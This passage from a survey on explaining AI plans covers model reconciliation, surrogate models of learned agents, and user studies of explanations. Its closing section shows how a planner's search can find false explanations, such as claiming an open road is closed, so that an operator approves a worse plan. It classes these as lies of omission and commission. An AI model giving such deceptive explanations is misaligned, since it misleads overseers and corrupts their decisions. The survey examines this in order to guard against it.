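Suppose another team member knows that the direct road is closed and has never heard of the tunnel, but wrongly believes that the road from the ridge to the crater is closed too. This person expects the rover to use the plain in both directions, at a cost of 13. The planner can choose that plan without explaining anything, for a score of 4α, or it can choose the ridge plan and explain that the road from the ridge to the crater is open, for a score of 1. The ridge plan is better if α is greater than 0.25.

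Even the plan closest to what a person expects sometimes needs an explanation. In a search-and-rescue example by Chakraborti and colleagues, rubble blocks the route that the commander expects. The robot can clear rubble from another passage and explain one change to the map, or take a lower-cost route through a collapsed wall and explain three. In a set of such tasks, the robot's optimal plans had an average cost of 5.5 and needed 2.5 changes explained. Compromise plans had a cost of 8.5 and needed one change explained, and fully expected plans had a cost of 16 and needed none.

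Lower values of α may suit a robot with a poor radio link, but the team member who expects the route across the plain would then approve it without learning that the ridge road is open or that the plan costs 4 more than necessary. Their mistaken belief would remain and could affect the next decision.

### What if the planner doesn't know the human's model?

These methods depend on an estimate of what the human believes. Sreedharan and colleagues wrote in 2021 that "there is, of course, no PDDL inside the human's head". If the estimate omits a false belief, the program cannot detect that the belief needs correcting. Even a list of every difference between the program's model and the estimate can be incomplete if the estimate is wrong.

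The basic method also assumes that the human can find the best plan in their own model. Someone who can't may accept a poor plan or reject a good one even after hearing a complete explanation. To allow for this, Sreedharan and colleagues suggest requiring only that the plan's cost in the human's model be within a fixed margin of the optimum.

A program can learn its estimate of the person's model from experience. It can keep a set of models that fit what it has observed, with a probability for each uncertain statement, and then look for a conformant explanation. *Model-Free Model Reconciliation* (Sreedharan, Hernandez and colleagues, 2019) describes a program that has no explicit model of the person and learns from interactions which explanations to give.

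A separate problem is that the usual definition assumes both models use the same facts and action names. A planner can tell the human that the rover lacks a lamp if its model includes the term "lamp". But if the human thinks of the tunnel as "too dangerous", the planner's model may have no single statement that corresponds to that belief.

Besch, Mai and colleagues (2026), in *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics*, use a language model to address both problems. Their robot is an arm mounted on a wheelchair, for people with severe motor impairments. When the user asks something like "Why can't you grasp the greenish cup?", the system doesn't try to work out everything the user believes. It looks for the one difference that could have prompted the question:

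1. It checks whether the object is in the robot's database. If not, it explains that the robot doesn't know this kind of object.
2. It checks whether the robot can perform the action now. If so, it tells the user that nothing prevents the action.
3. It checks whether the robot has located the object in the room. If not, it reports that the object is missing from the robot's picture of the scene.
4. It checks whether an unmet precondition blocks the action. If so, it reports the precondition. Otherwise, it explains that the robot hasn't learned the action.

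The language model, Mistral Small 3.2 (2025), matches the user's words to the robot's terms, for example "greenish cup" to "green_mug". The preconditions come from a PDDL model.

Besch and colleagues tested the system on 40 situations, running each three times. It was right every time about missing objects and in 78.8% of cases about unmet preconditions. A version without access to the robot's models did considerably worse, so the language model wasn't relying on common sense alone. The accuracy figures average ratings by one of the researchers and by the same language model. The two sets of ratings agreed closely, but neither was independent of the system.

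Unusual terms caused many of the errors. For example, the robot's database listed a kitchen cabinet under its product name, "ikea_bagganas", which the language model sometimes misinterpreted as a bag. Adding a dictionary of such terms raised the accuracy for preconditions to 92.4%. Such a matching error could give the user a fluent explanation about the wrong object.

The system also answers a narrower question than the one about the ridge plan. The robot performs one action at a time under the user's guidance, and the system explains why an action isn't available. It doesn't explain why a sequence of actions is better than the alternatives, which Besch and colleagues leave for future work.

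### When the human is right

Model reconciliation changes only the human's model, and every change has to agree with the planner's model. Vasileiou and colleagues list a correct agent model among the usual assumptions, but Sreedharan and colleagues write that the planner's explanations can only draw on its own model, which may be wrong, and that a longer dialogue might have to correct that model instead of the human's.

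Suppose a crew has reopened the direct road and the team member knows it, but nobody has updated the planner's model. The program would still produce "The direct road is closed" as its smallest complete explanation. If the team member believed it, they would give up a correct belief and approve a worse plan than necessary. The definitions of a complete or monotonic explanation don't rule this out. The explanation is still useful if the team member treats it as a claim to check, because it identifies the fact on which the two models disagree.

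Besch and colleagues' system lets the user dispute the robot's explanations. If the robot reports that it can't use the microwave because the door is closed, the user can reply, "But the microwave is open!" The system then overwrites that fact in the robot's model and recomputes which actions are possible. If the user insists that a missing object is there, another program looks for it in the camera image and may suggest moving the wheelchair for a better view. If that doesn't help, the system adds the object anyway and asks the user to steer the arm towards it to record its position. Users can correct facts about the current scene this way, but teaching the robot a new kind of object or action usually takes an expert.

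Accepting the user's word is reasonable when the user can see the microwave. It would be riskier for a rover whose operator is relying on memory. If the operator wrongly insisted that the direct road was open, no one would discover the mistake until the rover reached the closed road. Someone should therefore look for independent evidence, such as a recent image of the road, before changing the model.

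## Explaining agents whose internal models are learned

Model reconciliation compares two written models, but an agent that acts from learned weights may not have a written model. Suppose a neural network drives the rover from camera images and always goes by the ridge. If the operator asks, "Why not use the tunnel?", the explanation cannot cite a precondition, because the network's calculations contain none. The operator also wants an answer about tunnels and lamps rather than weights.

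One solution is to build a symbolic model after the fact and use it to explain the agent's behaviour. Such a model is called a *surrogate*, which imitates the agent or its simulator but isn't used by the agent to make decisions. Another solution is to look for a plan inside the agent's network.

### Finding out why the user's alternative fails

Sreedharan, Soni and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Gap*, start from a contrastive question in which the foil is a complete alternative plan. They need a simulator that shows the result of any action, including whether it fails. The simulator can itself be a neural network. The method has six steps:

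1. The user lists concepts that might matter, such as "the rover has a lamp", with examples of states where each is present or absent.
2. A program trains a classifier to detect each concept, so that it can turn any internal state into a list of facts.
3. The program runs the foil in the simulator and records the first action that fails.
4. It lists the concepts that are absent at that point. Each could be the missing precondition.
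5. It samples other states by taking random walks from the plan and the foil. If the failed action works in a sampled state, the program removes every candidate that is absent there.
6. It reports a remaining candidate. If there are none, it reports that the list of concepts is insufficient.

Suppose the tunnel foil fails when the rover has no lamp, a folded antenna and no sample. Two sampled states are enough to find the reason:

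| State where driving through the tunnel works | Lamp | Antenna unfolded | Sample on board | Candidates left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | yes | yes | no | lamp, antenna |
| Second | yes | no | yes | lamp |

A concept that is almost always present would survive this test even if it were irrelevant. The program therefore calculates a confidence. Let *q* be the probability so far that a concept is a precondition, and *p* the share of all states that contain it. Each time the action works in a state with the concept, the probability rises to

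*q* / (*q* + *p*(1 − *q*))

If *q* starts at 0.5 and 20% of all states include a lamp, three successes raise it to 0.99. For a concept present in 99% of states, three successes raise it only to 0.51. The full calculation also allows for classifier errors. Without this, a single misreading sometimes eliminated the true precondition.

If the foil works but costs more than the agent's plan, the program looks for concepts that explain the cost. For a set of concepts K and an action *a*, it estimates

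cost(K, *a*) = the lowest cost of *a* in any state where all of K hold

It then looks for a small number of concepts that put the foil's total cost above the plan's. In an example from the video game Montezuma's Revenge, the agent's plan is to jump over a skull, at a total cost of 20, and the user suggests attacking the skull instead. The explanation is that attacking with a skull on the left costs at least 500. This figure comes from sampled states, so a single state outside the sample where this attack costs less would make it false.

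### Test results

For Montezuma's Revenge, Sreedharan and colleagues wrote four failing foils and chose ten concepts for each of two screens. They also tested variants of Sokoban. In some, a switch either makes it possible to push the box or lowers the cost of pushing it. In another, pushing from pink squares has a cost of 10 instead of 1. People who had tried these variants supplied the concepts. The classifiers were more than 99% accurate on average, and the program found the right precondition or cost every time.

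Its confidence varied much more. It was above 0.99 for the costs in Sokoban and 0.86 for one Montezuma foil. For the other three Montezuma foils it was only about 0.5, because the missing preconditions, such as not being on a rope, were common. A system that withheld explanations with confidence below 0.9 would have withheld all four correct answers for Montezuma.

In a user study, 19 of 20 participants preferred an explanation that named the missing precondition to one that only showed which action had failed. For explanations about costs, Sreedharan and colleagues report in one place that 16 of 20 preferred the explanation with concepts, and in another that 14 did. A result of 14 out of 20 would not be statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

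Another 48 people played the version of Sokoban in which the box won't move until the switch is on. When they tried a forbidden push, the game restarted and showed an explanation. Players who read which concept was missing finished in 44 seconds on average. Those who saw a *saliency map*, which highlights the parts of an image that most affect a network's output, took 134 seconds. The written explanation gave players the rule, while the map only highlighted an area that included the switch. The rule helped players, but all the explanations were correct, so the study doesn't show whether people would notice a wrong one.

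### Questioning an agent to learn its model

An operator may want to know what an agent can do before asking about a particular plan. *Asking the Right Questions* (Verma, Marpally and Srivastava, 2019) presents a program that works this out by questioning the agent. Each question consists of a starting state and a sequence of actions. The agent tries the sequence in a simulator and answers with the number of actions it completed and the state it reached.

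The program settles one detail of the model at a time because there are too many possible models to test them all. Even with two actions and five facts, there are 7¹⁰, or about 282 million, because each fact can relate to each action's precondition and effect in seven ways. One detail might be whether sampling requires a lamp, requires that there be no lamp, or doesn't depend on the lamp. A conventional planner looks for a question whose answer would differ between two of these versions.

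Here, the program could put the rover in the crater without a lamp and tell it to take a sample. If the rover succeeds, the program can discard every model in which sampling requires a lamp. If it fails, the cause might be another unmet requirement, so the program finds a similar state in which sampling works and tests the differences between the two states one by one.

Verma and colleagues proved that this process always ends with models that behave exactly like the agent's. The proof assumes that each action has one outcome, that the user's vocabulary can express the agent's model, and that the simulator is correct. In tests on ten competition domains, the program needed between 17 and 535 questions. It also recovered the models of two games that showed their states as images, using classifiers the researchers had written. But all these agents had a symbolic model to recover, so the tests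 don't show how well such a model would fit an agent that learned its behaviour.

Even a correct model of basic actions may reveal little about an agent's abilities. *Discovering User-Interpretable Capabilities of Black-Box Planning Agents* (2021) explains that a list of the keystrokes available in a game doesn't show what an agent can achieve, because that depends on how it plans. The paper therefore describes a way to find higher-level capabilities. *Autonomous Capability Assessment of Sequential Decision-Making Systems in Stochastic Settings (Extended Version)* (2023) extends the questioning to actions with uncertain outcomes.

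Bramblett, Karia and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering and Learning Probabilistic Models of Black-Box AI Capabilities*, apply the approach to a wider range of agents, including some built on language models. Their program asks the agent to bring about a fact, such as "the room is clean", and records what happens. In their example, a robot has a vacuum cleaner and is either charged or at its charger. The learned model gives three possible outcomes:

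- 50%: the room is clean and the robot's battery is flat.
- 25%: the room is clean and the robot is at its charger.
- 25%: the battery is flat and the room is still dirty.

The program chooses its next test by looking for one on which its two models disagree. The pessimistic model makes predictions only for states in which the program has seen the agent try the task. The optimistic model extends each observed pattern to every state where no observation contradicts it. When the program stops, it returns the pessimistic model.

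### Measuring how closely a surrogate matches the agent

The closeness of this match is called *fidelity*. If someone knows the agent's true model, they can count how many preconditions and effects the surrogate gets right, as Verma and colleagues did. For uncertain outcomes, Bramblett and colleagues use the average difference between the predicted and true probabilities:

(1/N) Σ |P_surrogate(*s′* | *s*, *c*) − P_agent(*s′* | *s*, *c*)|

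Here, *s* is the state before the agent uses capability *c*, *s′* is the state afterwards, and the sum covers all N transitions possible for the agent. If the true probabilities for the cleaning robot were 40%, 30% and 30%, the average error over its three outcomes would be about 0.07.

Outside a benchmark, nobody knows the true probabilities, so a tester has to estimate them from further runs. The average error can also be tiny even if the surrogate is badly wrong about what the robot does in a rare state, such as near a staircase.

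An explanation that closely matches a simulator may still misstate the agent's reasons. The method in *Bridging the Gap* can show that the tunnel foil fails because the rover has no lamp. But the network may never have evaluated the tunnel, and may choose the ridge only because most routes in its training data followed it. Sreedharan and colleagues acknowledge that an agent might not act according to its own model of the task, in which case the explanation could lead people to trust the agent more than they should. The explanation can still help someone compare the ridge and tunnel plans, but it is a poor basis for predicting what the network will do once the rover has a lamp.

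### Looking for plans inside the network

Bush and colleagues, who decoded plans from a Sokoban-playing network, also tested whether the network used them. They built levels with a short route, which the agent normally took, and a long one. They altered the network's activations to represent "never step here" on the short route and a first step along the long one. Depending on the layer they altered, the agent took the long route 90% to 99% of the time. Similar changes made it push a box the long way round 56% to 81% of the time. Random changes of about the same size produced these results 4% to 34% of the time.

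Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, read such plans without training classifiers. They studied a similar network, whose memory consists of 96 *channels*, each a grid of numbers matching the board. In some channels, a high number on a square means that a box there will move in a particular direction. The network extends these paths forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. When a path hits an obstacle, negative numbers spread back along it and erase the last few steps.

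To test this account, Taufeeque and colleagues erased what the channels had stored from the previous step. Erasing the 59 channels that represent paths cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37. Erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels still cut the share by 41.3%, so the difference wasn't just due to the number of channels. They also strengthened the connections that extend paths, which let a network trained on 10×10 boards solve a 40×40 level.

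This is stronger evidence about the agent's own decisions than a surrogate can provide, because changing the supposed plan changes what the agent does. But it is incomplete, since Taufeeque and colleagues couldn't interpret 21 of the channels. They found the same patterns in four other networks, but these also played Sokoban, where each square of the board has a matching place in the network's memory. Bush and colleagues also found signs of planning in a simplified Pac-Man game, but they leave open whether agents in general learn to plan.

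A decoded route, like any list of actions, doesn't include reasons. The operator could see arrows from the base to the ridge without learning that the tunnel requires a lamp.

Explanations of a network's parts usually can't be checked against a known correct answer. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) warns against treating human-written explanations as the correct answer, because they can be incomplete or subjective. In some cases, automated systems produced more accurate explanations than earlier researchers had. The paper proposes testing whether parts of the network can replace one another, which doesn't rely on expert judgement.

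### When the vocabulary lacks the right concept

If the operator's list of concepts in the rover example didn't include the lamp, the second sampled state would eliminate the last candidate, and the program would report that it needs more concepts. It could then prompt the operator for some, perhaps by highlighting the parts of an image that seem to matter.

A listed concept can hide a missing one if the two always occur together. Suppose engineers always fit the lamp with a camera, and the list includes only the camera. Every successful trip through the tunnel would then involve a camera, so the program would report that the tunnel requires one. More samples of the same kind would only increase its confidence. Exposing the error would require testing a rover with a camera but no lamp.

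In practice, the concepts people supply often overlap. Sreedharan and colleagues found that many of the concepts supplied for Sokoban were correlated or even described the same thing. They still treated the concepts as independent when calculating confidence, to keep the experiments simple.

### Why a validator can't settle the matter

A validator can prove that the ridge plan is valid because the domain model defines what "valid" means. But when the statement "driving through the tunnel requires a lamp" is inferred from samples, it is a generalisation about every state in which the rover might enter the tunnel. One successful trip without a lamp would disprove it, but successful trips with a lamp would prove it only if they covered every relevant state.

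The operator can still test the explanation by running the foil again to confirm that it fails, then adding a lamp in the simulator to see whether the foil succeeds. This is better evidence than a confidence figure alone, but it covers only one situation and depends on the simulator. Using VAL to check a plan against the surrogate wouldn't solve the problem either, because the network might not follow a plan that is valid in the surrogate. A planner's model can also be wrong, but the planner at least uses it to choose the plan.

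### The case for a shared symbolic language

Kambhampati, Sreedharan and colleagues (2021) argue in *Symbols as a Lingua Franca for Bridging Human-AI Chasm* that AI systems should communicate with people in symbols, whatever they use internally. Otherwise, people would have to learn the system's internal representations, or both sides would have to exchange raw data such as images and videos. They argue that for tasks with explicit rules, raw data alone places an "intolerably high cognitive load" on people.

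Symbols would also let people give advice. An operator could tell the rover never to enter a tunnel after dark, instead of comparing dozens of recorded drives to convey the same preference. People must already understand the symbols, because abstractions that a system develops for its own efficiency may mean nothing to them. Kambhampati and colleagues would keep other forms of communication too, and they accept that demonstrations may suit skills that are hard to put into words.

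They also concede several problems. Classifiers will sometimes misidentify concepts, and the initial vocabulary will usually be incomplete. A system interpreting a person's demonstration may force it to fit existing concepts instead of detecting that one is missing. A system that outperforms people might rely on concepts that no person has, and would then have to teach them before it could explain itself.

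Sreedharan and colleagues warn in *Bridging the Gap* that explanations in the user's own terms can also reinforce what the user already believes. An operator will put the lamp on the list if they suspect it matters, but will leave out the tunnel's slope if they have never thought about it. The confidence figure offers limited protection, because the program can assess only the concepts that somebody included.

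## Testing whether plan explanations help people

Researchers can prove, without showing it to anyone, that "the direct road is closed" is the smallest complete explanation of the ridge plan. Finding out whether the team member will understand the explanation or make a better decision after hearing it takes an experiment with people. How to interpret the results depends on who takes part and what the researchers compare and measure.

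### Participants, comparisons and measures

The people who would use these explanations at work, such as mission planners, are hard to recruit. Eifler, Brandao and colleagues write in *Plan-Property Dependencies are Useful* that NASA employees would have been ideal for their Mars rover task, but administrative reasons ruled this out. Most studies use students or paid online participants instead. These participants have no stake in the plan, so researchers often offer a bonus for good results. The task also has to be hard enough that people need explanations, but not so hard that they give up.

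An experiment measures the value of having an explanation at all if its comparison group receives none, but only the effect of the format if that group receives the same information in another format. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026) tests both the value of an explanation and the choice between two kinds, for software agents that choose actions from explicit beliefs, goals and intentions. Participants receive a full explanation, a contrastive one or none, and at the end everyone says which of the two kinds they prefer.

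Researchers can then measure four things:

- *Satisfaction* is how helpful or clear people say the explanation was.
- *Understanding* is how well they can answer questions about the plan.
- *Task performance* is how good a result they achieve.
- *Justified trust* is how well their acceptance matches the quality of the plans, so that they accept good ones and reject bad ones.

People can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. In Bercher and colleagues' home-theatre study, how certain people felt poorly predicted whether they succeeded. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) describes a 2021 experiment by Bansal and colleagues with over 1,500 people. Participants who saw an explanation with each of an AI model's recommendations were more likely to accept the recommendations, even wrong ones.

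A simple measure of justified trust is

*J* = share of good plans accepted − share of bad plans accepted

Suppose people accept 80% of good plans and 60% of bad ones without explanations. With explanations, they accept 95% of good plans and 75% of bad ones. *J*, the difference between the two acceptance rates, stays at 20 percentage points, so the explanations made people more willing to accept any plan without helping them tell good from bad. In an experiment that used only good plans, this would look like an improvement, with correct decisions rising from 80% to 95%. Even if one plan in ten were bad, the share of correct decisions would rise from 76% to 88%. An evaluator therefore has to include bad plans and report the two acceptance rates separately.

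### Judging a rescue robot's routes

In 2019, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and others tested model reconciliation on people in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*. Their 2017 paper has the same main title. Twenty-seven participants played the commander of a search-and-rescue robot. Each saw 12 maps, which could differ from the robot's, with a proposed route on each. They had to decide whether each route was the best one or merely workable. They could also pass, or ask for an explanation in the form of corrections to their map.

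A correct answer earned 50 points, a wrong one lost 20, and requesting an explanation lost 5. Since a correct answer was worth 70 points more than a wrong one, requesting an explanation raised the expected score if it increased the chance of being right by more than 5/70, or about 7 percentage points.

Some explanations listed every difference between the maps, and some were minimally complete. Others showed that the route would work but, on a few maps, didn't show that it was the best. In all these cases, participants who asked for an explanation mostly gave the right answer, which suggests that people can tell whether a set of corrections shows a plan to be optimal. Most also found the explanations helpful and easy to understand, and a majority strongly agreed that their trust in the robot had grown.

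The experiment doesn't show that explanations improved decisions, because every group received them. After a complete explanation, "the best route" was always the right answer, so someone who simply trusted the robot would have scored as well as someone who checked. The researchers warned of a 400-point penalty for accepting a route that the robot couldn't follow, but none of the maps contained such a route.

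The analysis of correct answers also left out people who didn't ask for an explanation. Sreedharan and colleagues' 2021 paper reports the same experiments with the same participants, so it isn't a replication. They explain that people who didn't ask might have had something other than the displayed map in mind, in which case the theory wouldn't apply to them. Leaving them out is reasonable for testing the theory, but people who have to approve real plans may not ask either. When a route was worse than necessary on their map, participants failed to ask for an explanation about 40% of the time. The researchers think this was mostly because people couldn't always work out the best route. When the route was the best on their map, participants still asked for an explanation about a third of the time, perhaps because of the threatened penalty.

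In a companion experiment, 22 people had to explain 12 plans to a teammate with a faulty map. The 12 participants who were free to choose how to explain the plans mostly corrected every difference. The other ten were told to use as little information as possible and mostly gave minimally complete explanations. People may therefore tend to correct everything unless communication is limited, for example by a poor radio link, although the maps contained few differences and there was no time limit. The researchers had shown everyone how to mark corrections on a map, so the experiment doesn't establish that people would naturally explain plans this way. Participants were more confident that the corrections were necessary than that they were sufficient. Some added notes comparing the costs of different routes, much like a contrastive explanation.

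Model reconciliation algorithms usually treat all differences between models as equally important. In *Towards Understanding User Preferences for Explanation Types in Model Reconciliation*, Zahedi, Olmo and colleagues (2019) used plans for transporting cargo to study whether people do the same. People preferred explanations about the effects of actions. For the Fetch robot, this would favour "tucking in the arm lowers the torso" over "moving requires a lowered torso". This preference could help a program choose between two explanations of the same size, but it doesn't show which one people understand better.

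### Comparing plans side by side

Krarup and colleagues tested their contrastive method on 20 volunteers, including engineers, software developers and students. All of them used the program to explore the warehouse plan with Tom and Jerry, and could ask contrastive questions and receive hypothetical plans. For ten participants, the program coloured the differences between the plans and highlighted the costs. The other ten saw the two plans side by side without these aids.

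The group with highlighting asked 5.1 questions on average and spent 24.2 minutes with the program, compared with 3.7 questions and 21.1 minutes for the other group. Participants then rated several statements about the explanations from 1 to 5. The median rating was 4 with highlighting and 3 without.

Krarup and colleagues report a *t* statistic of 5.57 and a p-value of about 0.0000001. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the highlighting had no effect. With 20 independent participants, that *t* would give a p-value of about 0.00003. The reported value fits about 160 independent ratings, or eight per person, so they probably treated each rating as if it came from a different person. Ratings from one person tend to be similar, so treating them as independent overstates the evidence.

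Since both groups had the hypothetical plans, the study shows only that people liked the highlighting. It didn't test whether contrastive questions improve understanding or help people find a better plan. Some participants also wanted to know the rules behind the plan.

### Choosing goals with and without conflict explanations

Eifler and Hoffmann ran a small pilot of their system for explaining conflicts between goals. Six planning researchers tried to find the most valuable combination of goals for the two delivery trucks, where the maximum value was 14. The three who could ask why a plan left out a goal all reached 9, while the other three averaged 7.3. Without one person who gave up early, that average rises to 8.5, so a single participant accounts for much of the difference between the groups.

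In 2022, Eifler, Brandao and colleagues reported a much larger experiment in *Evaluating Plan-Property Dependencies*. They recruited online participants for three tasks. For each task, one group of 50 could ask about conflicts and another group of 50 couldn't. Each goal had a fixed number of points, and participants had up to 30 minutes to find an achievable combination with a high total. They received £5 plus a bonus of up to £2.50, depending on their total. The researchers wanted to see whether people would understand the conflicts well enough to maximise the points themselves, although a planner could have done so directly.

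The average total was higher with explanations in all three tasks. The p-values for the difference were:

| Task | Minimal conflicts | After 9 minutes | After 18 minutes | After 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning a family's afternoon | 25 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Delivering packages | 37 | 0.46 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Operating a Mars rover | 102 | 0.16 | 0.65 | 0.88 |

Explanations seem to have helped with the first two tasks. In the rover task, people without explanations did about as well as those with them. But participants rated the explanations about 6 out of 7 for helpfulness in every task, so the ratings didn't indicate where the explanations made a measurable difference.

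Experience may have mattered in the rover task, which had the most conflicts. People who had used the system before did better than newcomers. Among experienced users, the advantage of having explanations was larger but still not statistically significant.

Eifler and colleagues excluded anyone in the explanation group who asked no questions. They couldn't apply the same filter to the other group, whose members had no way to ask. If those who asked no questions were less motivated, excluding them would have raised the explanation group's average even if the explanations were useless. Comparing the full original groups would avoid this problem.

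When asked what explanations they would have liked, 16% of the people who had received none suggested information about how goals depend on each other. Another 14% wanted to know more about the rules, such as whether one truck could leave a package for another to pick up. Conflict explanations don't answer questions about the rules, because they are meant for users who already understand the model.

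### Chatting about conflicts or choosing from a menu

In a 2026 study, Fouilhé and colleagues compared two ways of delivering conflict explanations. Of the online participants, 66 used the chat system and 65 chose from fixed questions and got template answers. Everyone had 15 minutes to find a valuable combination of the 19 family activities, and the maximum score was 27 points. Participants could see which goals each plan achieved but not the plan itself, so the study tested their choice of goals rather than their ability to judge a plan.

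The chat group averaged 20.8 points and the template group 20.5, with standard deviations of 4.3 and 4.4. The uncertainty of this difference follows from the size and spread of the two groups:

difference = 20.8 − 20.5 = 0.3
standard error = √(4.3²/66 + 4.4²/65) ≈ 0.76
95% confidence interval ≈ 0.3 ± 1.98 × 0.76, or −1.2 to 1.8

The results are therefore compatible with a gain of almost 2 points from the chat, a loss of about 1 point, or no effect. The difference is 0.07 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.27 to 0.41. If the true difference were 0.3 points, a study would need roughly 3,300 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

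The chat group rated the explanations as significantly more helpful. They asked half as many questions, an average of 11.4 compared with 22.8, though one chat question could trigger several computations. About 62% of their questions were suggested by the system.

In the chat group, people who asked more questions tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.33), but the template group showed no such pattern. Fouilhé and colleagues take this as a sign that people benefit more from the chat when they engage with it. More motivated people might ask more questions and also score higher for other reasons, but that alone wouldn't explain why only the chat group showed the pattern.

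This experiment had no group without explanations because the 2022 experiment had already found a benefit. But the family task in that experiment had 25 minimal conflicts, while the task in this one had 224. The 2022 rover task, which had 102 conflicts, showed no clear benefit, so it is uncertain whether either explanation format helped here.

### An experiment with faulty plans

In *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 30 online participants to accept or reject plans for a robot with two grippers to move balls between rooms. Participants judged two plans in each of four conditions. The plans came from either Fast Downward, a planner whose plans were always correct, or GPT-4o (2024), whose plans were wrong half the time.

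| Condition | When participants decided | Correct decisions out of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Fast Downward | Before learning whether the plan was correct | 1.76 |
| GPT-4o | Before learning whether the plan was correct | 1.52 |
| GPT-4o with an explanation | After reading the explanation | 1.76 |
| GPT-4o with a revision | After choosing where to revise the plan and seeing the result | 1.38 |

The improvement from 1.52 to 1.76 with explanations was statistically significant. But each explanation revealed whether the plan was correct, for example by saying that it was wrong because the robot hadn't moved one of the balls. The improvement might come from the verdict alone, which a validator could supply. A fairer comparison group would have received the verdict without the reason. Even when told whether the plan was correct, participants made the wrong decision 12% of the time. Chen and colleagues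 also prepared the explanations by hand, so the experiment doesn't show whether GPT-4o could have found and explained its own mistakes.

Overall accuracy is hard to interpret when the share of good plans varies. Someone who accepted every plan would score 2 with Fast Downward and 1 with GPT-4o, so the higher score for Fast Downward doesn't mean that people examined its plans more carefully. The totals also don't show how often people accepted a wrong plan.

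Participants trusted the more reliable planner more. Before learning whether a plan was correct, they rated their trust in Fast Downward at 5.68 out of 7 and in GPT-4o at 3.97. Explanations didn't change trust significantly. With revisions, final trust in GPT-4o was 4.45, compared with 3.85 without them, and accuracy was lower. Neither difference was significant, but Chen and colleagues suggest people may have checked revised plans less critically because they assumed the planner had corrected its mistakes.

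### Where the results agree and clash

| Study | People and comparison | Main result | Plans that people should reject |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (2019), also in Sreedharan and colleagues | 27 judged routes, with no group lacking explanations; 22 explained plans | Most who asked for an explanation judged the route correctly | None that the robot couldn't follow |
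| Zahedi and colleagues | People considered several kinds of model difference | They preferred explanations about effects | Not part of the question |
| Krarup and colleagues | 10 with highlighted differences, 10 without | Median satisfaction of 4 against 3 | None; participants explored one plan |
| Eifler and colleagues | 50 with and 50 without explanations in each of three tasks | Better results in two tasks, no clear gain in the third | None; participants chose goals |
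| Fouilhé and colleagues | 66 with chat, 65 with templates | Higher ratings for chat, no clear difference in results | None; participants chose goals |
| Chen and colleagues | 30 people, each in all four conditions | More correct decisions after explanations that included the verdict | Half of GPT-4o's plans |

People mostly liked the explanations they received, although Bercher and colleagues found slightly lower ratings with explanations than without. The results for task performance are less consistent. The clearest gains came when one group had information about conflicts that the other lacked. People rated highlighting above plain text, and chat above templates, when both groups had much the same information. Highlighting or chat might still improve decisions, but Krarup and colleagues didn't measure this, and Fouilhé and colleagues' study was too small to detect a modest effect.

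Participants in both the contrastive and the conflict studies asked for the rules behind the plans. This suggests that a system should explain its model in addition to comparing plans or listing conflicts, though none of the experiments tested such a combination.

The explanations in these studies also came from models that were correct for the task. In the rescue experiment, for example, the robot's map was always right, so participants never lost points by believing a correction. The studies don't show whether people would notice when an explanation is based on a faulty model. Results from volunteers with less than an hour's practice also may not apply to an expert who has worked on the same kind of plan for years.

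### Designing a test with bad plans

A validator can already reject invalid plans more reliably than a person can. A test of explanations for the rover should therefore concentrate on faults that a validator would miss:

- The rover uses the plain in both directions, although the ridge is cheaper.
- The plan avoids the direct road, which a crew has reopened.
- The goal leaves out the return to base, so the plan ends in the crater.

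Only half the participants would receive explanations computed from the model. All of them would need the same independent evidence, such as a recent photograph of the direct road and a written description of the mission, because without it they could only guess whether the model or the goal was wrong. They would also judge good plans, so that rejecting every plan wouldn't earn a high score.

The main results would be the two acceptance rates and *J*. The researchers should also ask participants what is wrong with each plan they reject, because someone might reject the plan that ends in the crater only because they dislike the ridge. Similarly, the experiment in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) was designed to test whether explanations help people identify why an agent in a computer game failed, with 37 participants who received explanations and 33 who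 didn't. Another useful precaution, described in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), is to control how often the AI is right.

Suppose good explanations would reduce the share of bad plans that people accept from 60% to 40%. If each person judged one bad plan, an experiment would need about 95 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual 5% significance level. Fewer people would be needed if each judged several bad plans, but the analysis would have to account for the similarity between one person's answers.

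## Guarding against explanations that mislead

An explanation of a plan can mislead because it contains a false statement, because it is true but leaves out a fact that would have changed the listener's decision, or because a program garbled a correct formal answer when putting it into words. Listeners won't always notice. Masters, Gallagher and colleagues warn in *Rethinking Explainable AI* that people tend to overtrust explanations and rely too much on systems that seem transparent, even when the output follows best practice.

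### How a search for explanations can return a false one

Model reconciliation looks for changes to the human's model that make the plan optimal in that model. Normally, each change must also make the human's model agree with the planner's. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati point out in *Human-Aware Planning Revisited* that without this requirement, a planner could give explanations that its own model contradicts.

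Suppose the direct road from base to crater is open, and both the planner's model and the operator's model include this fact. The best plan costs 7, but the system proposes the ridge plan, which costs 9, perhaps because its supplier wants measurements from the ridge. The operator asks why the rover doesn't take the direct road. A search limited to true explanations finds none, because the models agree and the ridge plan isn't optimal in either. A search that can make any change to the operator's model soon finds "The direct road is closed". This short explanation is false, but it is complete because the ridge plan becomes optimal in the operator's model if the operator believes it.

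Chakraborti and Kambhampati, in *(How) Can AI Bots Lie?*, call this more general search a *persuasion process*. Its only inputs are the human's model and the plan, so the plan doesn't have to be good in the planner's model. They distinguish lies of omission, which deny something in the planner's model, from lies of commission, which invent something that isn't in it. Which kind a lie is can depend on how the modeller represents a fact. The rover's model lists open roads, so saying that an open road is closed is a lie of omission. If the model listed closed roads instead, the same statement would be a lie of commission.

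A false explanation can also support a plan that really is the best. In one example, a robot takes a roundabout route to photograph a swimming pool because rubble blocks the way in two places. The robot could instead give a shorter but false explanation, that a single door is blocked.

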